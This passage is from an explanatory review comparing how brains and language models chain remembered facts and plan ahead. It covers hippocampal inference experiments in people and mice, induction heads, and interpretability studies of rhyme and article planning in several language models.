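activity of pair i = e^(2nᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(2nⱼ))

The 2 sets how much the strongest pair dominates the others, and the 1 keeps activity low when nothing matches the cue. Both values are illustrative, and the full model also lets activity build up gradually. Each item's activity is the sum of the input from its pairs, except for A, which the question holds at 1.

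| Unit | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A–B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Pair B–C | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Pair E–F | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Item B | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Item C | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Item F | 0.09 | 0.04 |

On the first pass, A activates the pair A–B, which activates B. C and F are still equally active, so the model can't yet choose between them. On the second pass, B returns as input and activates B–C more than E–F, which makes C three times as active as F. The model has inferred A–C without storing any link between A and C.

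With integrative encoding, people link the memories mostly during learning, before they need to recall them. When the learner sees B–C, pattern completion brings A to mind, and the learner stores A, B and C as one memory. If the triples A–B–C and D–E–F each have a single unit, the same rule gives C an activity of 0.79 and F 0.11 on the first pass, so the answer needs no feedback.

Chaining takes extra steps when the learner answers a question, and the search becomes harder as the number of memories grows. Integration makes the later question easy, but the learner has to form links before knowing which ones will be useful. Singh and Schapiro also describe a third possibility, in which a more direct pathway through CA1 gradually builds overlapping representations of related items. This should work only if the learner sees the overlapping pairs in alternation, and a series of behavioural experiments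 found the expected signs of integration only when the pairs alternated. Singh and Schapiro think the hippocampus probably uses all three strategies under different conditions.

These strategies are hard to tell apart from brain activity. If people chain, B should become active when they answer, but an integrated A–B–C memory could also bring back B, along with C. Researchers can learn more by checking whether B and C become active together or separately, and where in the brain.

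### Signs of linking during learning

Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston (2012), in *Hippocampal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Activation during Retrieval-Mediated Learning Supports Novel Inference*, looked for brain activity related to the absent item while people were still learning. Their 26 volunteers saw pairs of pictures such as zucchini–pail and pail–truck. Each pair appeared three times, alternating with the pair that shared a picture with it. The third item in a triple was sometimes an object, like the truck, and sometimes an outdoor scene.

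This let the researchers compare moments when volunteers saw the same kind of image but might be thinking of different kinds. They trained a classifier to tell brain activity for scenes from activity for objects, then applied it to activity from when volunteers looked at two objects. The first time an A–B pair appeared, the classifier's scene score was the same whether C was going to be a scene or an object. The second and third times, after volunteers had also seen B–C, the score was higher if C was a scene. The object score followed the same pattern when volunteers looked at two scenes.

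Volunteers whose activity showed more of this effect later did better on A–C questions (r = 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people). Scores on these questions averaged 82%, against 92% for the studied pairs. The correlation fits integrative encoding, but people who had learned the individual pairs well also did much better at inference (r = 0.76). Good learners might therefore show more of the effect and also do better at inference, without one causing the other. The classifier also recognised only a category, so it could not show that someone looking at the zucchini and the pail was thinking of a particular lake.

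A further problem, Singh and Schapiro point out, is that the spreading activity in REMERGE can look much like integration in an fMRI signal. Seeing A and B could bring C to mind through B without creating a combined memory. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* describes four experiments in which people could infer A–C although their judgements about the source of their B–C memories were close to chance. A model that keeps the two memories separate accounts for this pattern, even though it could look like the result of blending them.

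### Hippocampal output as new input

The hippocampus sends most of its output to the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex and receives input from the superficial layers. If retrieved memories act as new cues, as in REMERGE's feedback loop, information about them should travel from the deep layers to the superficial ones and enter the hippocampus again. Kumaran and McClelland call this big-loop recurrence, to distinguish it from the smaller loops within CA3.

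Koster and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes*, using 7-tesla fMRI, whose strong magnet gives enough detail to separate the layers. According to the Cell Press announcement, 26 young adults learned pairs of photographs and had to draw conclusions by combining pairs. Koster and colleagues found signs of the retrieved item in the superficial layers, where input enters the hippocampus. The stronger the connection between the deep and superficial layers, the better people did at inference.

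This supports the part of REMERGE that makes chaining possible. But it is a correlation between people, and fMRI is too slow to track a memory as it passes around the loop. To show that people need the loop, an experimenter would have to interrupt the return path without impairing recall of the studied pairs.

### Sounds, pictures and rewards

*Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* (Barron, Reeve and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the moment of inference. It combines human imaging with recordings and interventions in mice. Subjects of both species first learned that certain sounds came before certain visual cues, and then learned which visual cues came before a reward. Finally, they heard the sounds alone, and the researchers measured whether the subjects looked for the reward. No sound had ever come with a reward, so to expect one, the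 subjects had to link the sound to the visual cue and the cue to the reward.

The 22 human volunteers did this in a virtual room over three days. On the first day, they had to learn at least 40 of 80 pairings between a sound and one of four coloured patterns. On the second day, they learned that two patterns usually led to a silver coin worth 20 pence and the other two to a worthless woodchip. On the third day, they made their inferences in a 7-tesla scanner. Because two patterns predicted each outcome, the researchers could separate brain activity for a pattern from activity for the outcome it predicted.

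The hippocampus was more active when volunteers inferred correctly than when they got it wrong. On correct trials only, its response to the sound also resembled its response to the associated pattern, although the pattern was no longer there. The value of the outcome did not explain this resemblance. So the memory of the pattern, the intermediate step, was active in the hippocampus at the moment of choice.

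Barron and colleagues found signs of the inferred outcome in the medial prefrontal cortex and in a part of the midbrain that probably contains dopamine neurons, but not in the hippocampus. Those regions represented the neutral woodchip as well as the rewarding coin, so the signal was not just a response to reward. They conclude that the hippocampus retrieves the picture that follows the sound, while other regions represent the outcome.

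Failing to detect a signal is weaker evidence than detecting one, especially with 22 people. But in mice, CA1 activity also represented the intermediate and not the outcome when the animals heard the sound. Many CA1 cells had responded clearly when the mice actually received the outcome, so the recording method could detect an outcome signal.

The mouse recordings also showed the order in which cells fired, which fMRI could not have shown. Cells that responded to a light tended to fire within 100 milliseconds after cells that responded to the matching tone, even though the light was off. Cells for the other light showed no such tendency. The mice had experienced the tone and the light in the same order.

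To test whether mice need the hippocampus for the inference, the researchers gave cells in its CA1 region a protein that stops them firing under yellow light. They switched on the light during the tone in half of the test trials. In trials without the light, the mice spent more time near the dispenser after the tone linked to sugar water than after the tone linked to plain water. With CA1 silenced, this difference disappeared. The light had no such effect on mice without the protein. In a separate test, silencing CA1 during the visual cues did not stop mice from seeking the reward that those cues predicted directly.

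So mice needed CA1 for the two-step judgement but not for the second step alone. They may have needed it to recall the light from the tone, to combine that memory with the outcome, or both. Testing the first step separately would help distinguish these possibilities. Silencing CA1 also stops everything else the region is doing, so it doesn't show what would happen if the cells for one light became active in place of the cells for another.

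The results are evidence against a fully integrated memory in the hippocampus, since cueing such a memory should bring back both the picture and the outcome. They also conflict with the version of REMERGE in which activity circulates until the hippocampal system itself contains the answer. However, the task took place over several days, which may have kept the memories more distinct and given the cortex time to take over part of the hippocampus's role. Barron and colleagues suggest that the outcome might also appear in the hippocampus if people learned everything in one day, as they do in many other studies.

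Not every inference seems to depend on the hippocampus in the same way. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* found no hippocampal activity related to the inference when people deliberately worked out an ordering in working memory (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Working through premises that were just put together may be closer to reasoning over a prompt than to retrieving old facts.

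### Links formed at rest

Barron and colleagues also recorded from the mice while they rested. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, very short bursts in which many cells fire together. Earlier work had shown that during ripples, cells often fire in the same order as they did during a recent experience, which neuroscientists call replay.

The researchers compared the first four recording days with the next four. In the later days, cells for the rewarded tone and cells for sugar water were more likely to fire in the same ripple, even when the recorded cells for the intermediate light stayed silent. The tone and the sugar had never occurred together, so this looks like a shortcut from one to the other. Cells for the tone and plain water showed no comparable increase, which suggests that the hippocampus prioritizes links that lead to a reward. During awake rest,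 the reward cells tended to fire before the tone cells, the reverse of the order in which a mouse would infer them.

These findings come only from mice, because detecting ripples requires electrodes in the brain. The researchers could record only a sample of cells, so unrecorded cells that responded to the light may have been active. They also didn't block the ripples to see whether inference suffered. Still, the results suggest that chaining and direct links can exist in the same animal, which may chain when it hears the tone and build a direct link while it rests.

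### Facts people have known for years

All these experiments tested newly learned pairs. The evidence on how people chain general knowledge, as in the Dallas question, is mostly indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from priming, in which one word makes people respond faster to another. "Tiger" primes "stripes", and David Balota and Robert Lorch reported in 1986 that "lion" does too, presumably because "lion" activates "tiger", which activates "stripes". This effect, called mediated priming, appeared when people read the second word aloud, but not when they had to decide whether it was a real word.

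Later studies used EEG, which records voltage from the scalp. The N400, a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after a word, is smaller when the word fits what came before. Chwilla, Kolk and Mulder found in 2000 that the N400 was smaller for words such as "stripes" after "lion", even when people were deciding whether each was a real word. So a relation between two words can affect the brain without showing up in response times on that task.

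Neither measure detects "tiger", though. Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued that pairs like "lion" and "stripes" are weakly related directly, so one could prime the other without an intermediate. The same shortcut problem arises in language models. Mediated priming is also a poor substitute for answering a question, because a person who reads "lion" has no reason to select "tiger" over "mane" or "Africa", whereas a person asked about Dallas has to find the state and then its capital.

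There is therefore very little direct neural evidence on two-hop recall of general knowledge. A good test would be to ask people questions like the Dallas one and look for a neural signal specific to Texas before one specific to Austin. The recording method would need to be fast and sensitive to content. Singh and Schapiro recommend MEG and intracranial electrodes for the related problem of separating chaining from integration, and the same methods would suit this test. The hippocampus may matter less here than in the A–B–C experiments, since people with hippocampal damage can keep much of the knowledge they had before the damage.

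### Induction heads and free recall

One comparison between models and human memory uses a different task, free recall, in which people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After people recall one word, the next word they recall tends to be one that was near it in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a mental context that drifts slowly as the list goes by. If tᵢ is the context at word i and cᵢ is the context that the word itself brings to mind, then

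tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ

A larger β makes the context change faster, and ρ keeps the context's overall size constant. Nearby words have similar contexts, so recalling "cat" brings back a context that also helps people recall the words around it.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a prompt contains "light cat table water" and later "cat" again, an induction head makes "table" more likely. In one known version of the mechanism, a head in an earlier layer finds the first "cat" and copies its position, and a head in a later layer uses that position to find the next word. CMR similarly goes from a word to a context and then to another word, using context where the induction head uses position.

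The researchers fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable values. The fitted drift rates were in the range found for people. In most models, removing the tenth of heads that best fitted CMR harmed the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text more than removing the same number of random heads did.

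The resemblance is real, but the close fit alone is limited evidence for it because CMR can describe such varied behaviour. With β set to 1, CMR can recall a list in strict order without ever skipping a word, which people rarely do. It also fitted some heads that attend mainly to an earlier copy of the same word and aren't induction heads in the usual sense. The human-like drift rates are therefore better evidence than the small fitting errors. As Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge, removing a head also removes everything else it does, so the damage may have nothing to do with the head's resemblance to human recall.

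Models differ more from people in which words they actually recall. A project page from Indiana University reports that models have a strong bias toward recalling the word that came immediately after the cue, whereas people can recall a range of nearby items. Removing induction heads almost eliminated this bias, while removing random heads reduced it only slightly. This result is compatible with the findings of Ji-An and colleagues, who fitted raw attention scores. The model then converts these scores into weights in a way that exaggerates the differences between them, so a head could have broad, human-like scores and still pass on mostly the next word.

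Either way, the comparison is about words in the prompt, which the model can still access, so it provides little evidence about how a model combines facts stored in its weights.

### Applying the four tests

On the error test, people and models seem to differ. Volunteers in the study by Zeithamova and colleagues chose between two options, so their 92% on studied pairs is what they would score if they knew 84% of the pairs and guessed the rest. If inference required knowing both pairs, and knowing one were independent of knowing the other, they should have scored about 85% on A–C questions. They scored 82%, so most of their errors could come from not knowing a pair, and few from failing to combine two pairs they knew. Language models often fail to combine facts they know. The comparison is rough because the volunteers could see the possible answers and were not limited to a single pass through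 a network.

The clearest similarity between people and language models is that both can represent the intermediate step. When people correctly inferred the link between a sound and a reward, the hippocampus represented the picture that connected them. Similarly, when language models go from a city to the capital of its state, they often represent the state. Both can probably also skip the intermediate step at times, people by linking memories during study and models by memorising shortcuts.

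Evidence from interventions is stronger for language models than for people, because no experiment on human inference is comparable to the Texas-for-California swap. Silencing CA1 in mice shows only that the region matters.

Language models and people both retrieve an intermediate item during multi-step recall, but this is limited evidence that they work alike. Any system that looks up one item and uses the result to look up another will have an intermediate, including an ordinary database. The similarity is real but coarse, and language models and brains carry out the steps differently.

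In REMERGE, the second pass searches the same memories as the first, so it doesn't matter where in the store a fact is. A transformer doesn't loop back through its layers in this way, so the second fact has to be available in a layer after the first hop. Biran and colleagues' back-patching in effect added a loop, and chain of thought provides another. Big-loop recurrence may let people do something similar without putting the intermediate result into words.

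Brains and language models also learn differently. The mice appear to have formed new links while they rested, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed between prompts, so any shortcut in the weights has to come from training. People can also remember an event after experiencing it once. A model can use a new fact in its prompt immediately, but it loses the fact when the prompt is gone unless another system stores it. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* models human memory as a similar arrangement, in which a network looks up stored records and uses them to produce its output. In this account, the hippocampus stores each event as a compressed summary plus its surprising details, and the neocortex reconstructs the event from them. If that comparison is right, the closest counterpart of the hippocampus is the store of records that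 a language model consults, rather than any of the model's own layers.

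## Do language models choose words before they reach them?

In two-hop recall, a model has to find an intermediate answer before it can produce the next word. When a model writes a rhyming line, the difficult word is the last one, which may be several tokens away. That word has to rhyme and make sense, and a line that begins badly may leave no word that does both. Since a language model outputs one token at a time, it might write a plausible line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Or it might choose a rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

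### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", expecting it to improvise the rhyme. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They then traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph and found that an important group of features was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Through attention, the candidate features fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, six words later.

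To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the word at the end of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break.

The words before the rhyme changed too. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

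The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines lead up to the new word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which followed a first line about moonlight. Others hardly prepare for it, as when a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure therefore measures only how often the injection determined the last word. The evidence that the model adapts the rest of the line comes from individual examples.

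The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their substitute network may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit result into a definition. On their account, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two causal conditions:

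1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, at least two tokens ahead.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce a context in which the word fits.

The second condition excludes cases where a model merely retrieves something early. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the early representation of Austin did not influence the wording that led up to it.

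Decoding a future word from a model's activations does not establish that the model chose the word in advance. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe trained on its activations could predict its output many tokens ahead, but only because the sequence is regular. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated this with an experiment modelled on earlier work that had treated successful decoding as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A probe could often predict, from the activity at the last token of the prompt, which of four common animals the model was about to mention. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer.

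They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information controlled the choice, the second animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed. The model still had access to the rest of its original prompt, so a plan spread over several tokens might have survived. But the sentences gave little sign of backward planning. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

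### "An" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of backward planning. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" for the right reason, the model needs information about the noun before it outputs the article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". All five models produced "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always produced "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with size across the other three, but only the 14B model exceeded 80%.

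When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models often went on to the intended noun, so finding the noun wasn't their main difficulty. In a similar task, models had to say how many animals were left after some had gone. Small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They had worked out the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

The researchers looked for planning features at the word "is", before the article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it directly promoted the planned noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the accountant example, these features activated others that promote "an". To test whether this pathway affected the model's choice, the researchers set the planning features to zero where the model had chosen correctly and multiplied their activity by five where it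 had chosen wrongly.

Zeroing the features made the model less likely to choose "an" when it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct answer was "a", as one would expect if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun mainly to choose "an". Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

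Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the connection from noun to article but fail to use it reliably. Far fewer planning features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

Much of the influence of the "accountant" planning features on "an" must pass through other features, such as those for "say an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the effects were much weaker than when the other features could change. A simpler explanation, that the representation of "accountant" happens to point in a direction that directly raises the score of "an", therefore can't account for the whole effect.

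A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word that it has already begun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models show the same kind of planning in "there is 1 dog left", where a single unit is less plausible. This example weakens the objection, although "there is 1" is itself a common phrase.

Success on one such task doesn't guarantee success on another. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, accuracy on "la" never exceeded 60%. Changing the planning features had little effect there, mostly because there were few to change. Results were better in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences, the largest model produced the expected measure word 52% of the time. They conclude that models learn to plan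 for one kind of case at a time, starting with the common kinds.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

In all these tasks, the planned word comes very soon. Couplets require a model to look further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in them than the rabbit example suggests.

Given 985 first lines on 43 topics, the 14B model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme, and about 80% if matching vowels were enough. Its usual method was closer to improvisation than to planning. For example, when it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", it began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that mark the approach of a line's end became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the rhyming sound forward in time for the last word.

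When the researchers boosted the near-end features too soon, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rate of about 60%. The rhyme features therefore affect a word that comes much later.

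To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the model had written under this intervention, along with lines it had written normally, and removed the last word from each. The model then had to finish both kinds of line while they again steered it towards the new rhyme. If the altered lines had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have finished them with it more often than it did the normal lines. It used the rhyme about equally often in both.

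In the 8B and 14B models, the intervention changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling does, but the changes did not clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach.

The models showed a few signs of planning over short distances. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word became active shortly before the word itself, such as a "say night" feature before "in the night". The researchers activated such features while the models were continuing ordinary stories. Activating a feature for "dream" could produce "had a recurring dream", in which the words before "dream" prepare for it. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced the target word in a coherent sentence that had adapted to it.

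### Both kinds of planning in 23 models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. It reports forward and backward planning in all 23 open models tested, which come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and have between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

Their method doesn't require a substitute network. They recorded a model's activity on many first lines that ended in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and on many that ended in another, such as "-ight". The difference between the averages gives a steering vector:

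v = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" − average activity for "-ing")

The researchers added the steering vector v to the residual stream at one token near the end of a first line that ended in "-ing", then let the model write the second line. In most models, the second line rhymed with "-ight" about as often as an unsteered second line rhymed with the first. Steering worked less well in the models that were worst at rhyming without it.

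The rest of the line often changed as well. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such a line leads towards its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, so that nothing in the prompt indicated that a rhyme was needed. They then had each model supply the missing word. All 23 models still produced a word with the intended sound more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured it. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines favoured the original one.

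Steering models from "eye" towards "heart" as the answer to a question also made the article "an" less common and "a" more common, again in all 23 models.

A further experiment with Gemma 3 27B tested whether steering changed the planned answer or just the grammar. Asked how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost, the model normally answers that there "are 3". Steering it towards "1" produced "is" in 93% of attempts and the wrong answer "1" in 58%. Just adding "is" to the prompt never produced the answer "1". The steering must therefore have altered something about the number, and the model used the altered information for both the verb and the answer. This prompt was a favourable case, and steering was much less effective on the others.

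### Where the rhyme can be read, and where it has an effect

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line break was the position that mattered. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

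The researchers first trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the probes did far better, and in the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break clearly outperformed one at the token after it. On this evidence alone, large models would seem to generally store plans at the line break.

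Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at one token with activity from a couplet that needed another rhyme. They did this at the last word of the first line and, separately, at the line break. These are the rates at which the largest models switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer:

| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
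| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

A probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but the rhyme information there had an effect in only one. Qwen3 and Llama continue to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The probe may work in these two models because attention has copied the rhyme to the line break, but they apparently make little use of that copy.

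In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activity at the last word is highly effective at changing the rhyme until around layer 30. After that, the line break matters more, and replacing the activity there in a single layer changes the rhyme up to 63% of the time.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only the information that these heads carry from the last word to the line break, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, nearly the full effect. Replacing the output of randomly chosen heads had no effect. The estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 attempts for each.

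Moving the information to the line break is closer to what most people would call preparation, because the model does it before writing the line. But a model that attends back to the first line could still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions if the information it retrieves there also influences the words before the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results are evidence about forward planning but not backward planning.

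### Models, tasks or criteria?

The three 2026 papers disagree most clearly about backward planning in couplets, mostly because their criteria for it differ. Differences between models can't be the main reason. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, and so did Maar and colleagues, but one paper reports little backward planning in these models and the other reports some.

| | Is the first line still in the prompt? | Is the model still steered? | Evidence for backward planning |
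|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Yes | The altered line leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does |
| Maar and colleagues | No | No | The line leads to its intended rhyme more often than chance |

In the first test, other factors strongly favor the new rhyme, so a small boost from the line's wording could easily go unnoticed. The second test removes those factors and can detect a small effect, so a model may well pass it and fail the first.

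The second test may also count some things as planning that aren't. The average activity for words such as "night", "light" and "bright" probably reflects their meaning as well as their sound, especially in the lower layers, where steering at the last word usually worked best. Steering could then lead the model to write about light, which would make the word "light" more likely even without planning.

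Ma and Rui used pairs of words that are close in meaning but need different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear" or "bliss" and "joy". Repeating the test of Maar and colleagues with such pairs would avoid much of this problem and show how much of the effect comes from sound.

The choice of items also matters for articles. The smallest Qwen-3 models never produced "an" correctly, whereas Maar and colleagues could shift the choice of article in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and their prompt included an example of each article. They also counted any shift in how often each article appeared, which is easier to achieve than a correct choice.

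The difference between the tasks explains why Hanna and Ameisen found backward planning for articles and little for couplets. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word. A line of verse can reach its rhyme in many ways, and the model can wait until near the end of the line to work out how.

Models also differ, mainly in where they store the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since the line break has an effect in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 70B.

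The papers also differ in what they count as the plan. The features in the rabbit couplet stood for particular words, while most of the work on open models concerns a rhyming sound, which the model can get directly from the first line. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the specific endings "light" and "night", they could change the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The section on the global workspace describes a swap between "fight" and "light". There is good evidence from many models that they carry a rhyme forward, but the evidence that they choose a particular word and write towards it still comes mostly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

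### By-product or preparation

Before any of these experiments, researchers knew that a model's activity contains information about later tokens. Each position has to predict only the next token, so Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* why this information is there. They considered two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

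The two explanations correspond to different parts of the training signal. Let ℓⱼ be the error in the prediction made at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones, which could produce pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but its training doesn't adjust the computation at those positions to make it more useful for later predictions.

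They first used an artificial task to confirm that pre-caching can occur. The model received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. A small network could do this well only by computing each sine as the number arrived, before it was needed. In one version of the task, a normally trained model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

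On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A normally trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for a myopic version and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favours the by-product explanation. But pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

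In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small models on children's stories and found a much larger difference. The loss was 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training, so pre-caching can matter a great deal even in a tiny model.

However, a model can pre-cache information without planning. Induction heads, for example, rely on a record of earlier tokens. This record may help only with predictions after the next one, so it counts as pre-caching, but it contains information about the past and doesn't represent any future word.

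Rofin and colleagues measured how much removing each feature in Gemma 2 2B affected later predictions, compared with its effect on the next prediction, and how closely the feature aligned with a linear map trained to predict tokens further ahead. If pre-caching were the source of this look-ahead, the two measures should have been positively correlated. They were negatively correlated, which suggests that much of what probes can predict about later tokens is a by-product.

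Results averaged over ordinary text may be a poor guide to unusual tasks. Couplets, for example, are rare in ordinary text, so a model could plan them without much effect on its average loss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models' internal activity before they produce a token relates mainly to the next few tokens when the text is generated from a grammar, but to more distant ones when the task is to find a path. These are associations, so they don't show that the activity causes the later tokens.

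The by-product explanation is a strong objection to treating decoded words as plans, but a much weaker objection to the interventions, because the two conditions depend on what a representation does, not on why it arose in training. For example, a model that represents "accountant" before the article can predict "an" better. Training could produce that representation solely because it improves next-token prediction, and the representation would still meet both conditions.

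Training may do little to encourage models to plan further ahead than this. Hanna and Ameisen point out that when a model wrongly predicts "a" during ordinary training, the text still supplies "an", so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own earlier output, which they suggest may encourage more planning. The results of Maar and colleagues are compatible with this, since models further trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on their measures of planning in couplets than versions without that training.

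The line break in the rabbit couplet is a better candidate for pre-caching than the article is, because it is hard to see how a representation of "rabbit" would help much in predicting the next word, "His". Myopic training could test this. If a model trained that way could still rhyme but no longer stored candidate words at the line break, that would mean models normally store those words there because they are useful later.

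## How far ahead do people prepare what they say?

A language model finishes computing one token before it starts on the next, however long that takes, but people have limited time to prepare each word as they speak. Dutch speakers produce 4.23 syllables a second in conversation, according to *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope*, or one every 236 milliseconds. They need about 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word as far as its first syllable. To speak fluently in short words, they must therefore prepare two or three at once.

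Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about how far ahead people plan what they say. Konopka (2018) contrasts two early views. Hermann Paul held in 1880 that speakers can build a sentence roughly one concept and one word at a time. Wilhelm Wundt held in 1900 that they first need the whole message, including who did what to whom. Distinguishing between the different things a speaker has to prepare resolves part of the disagreement.

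### From message to movement

Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, divide the production of a word into stages. The speaker settles on a concept and selects a lemma for it, an entry that specifies the word's grammar (that it is a noun, say, or a verb that takes an object) but not its sound. The speaker fits the lemma into the sentence, then retrieves the word's speech sounds, groups them into syllables, and prepares and makes the movements to say them. The speaker forms syllables late in this process because their boundaries depend on the surrounding sounds. For example, the "t" that ends a syllable in "select" begins one in "selecting".

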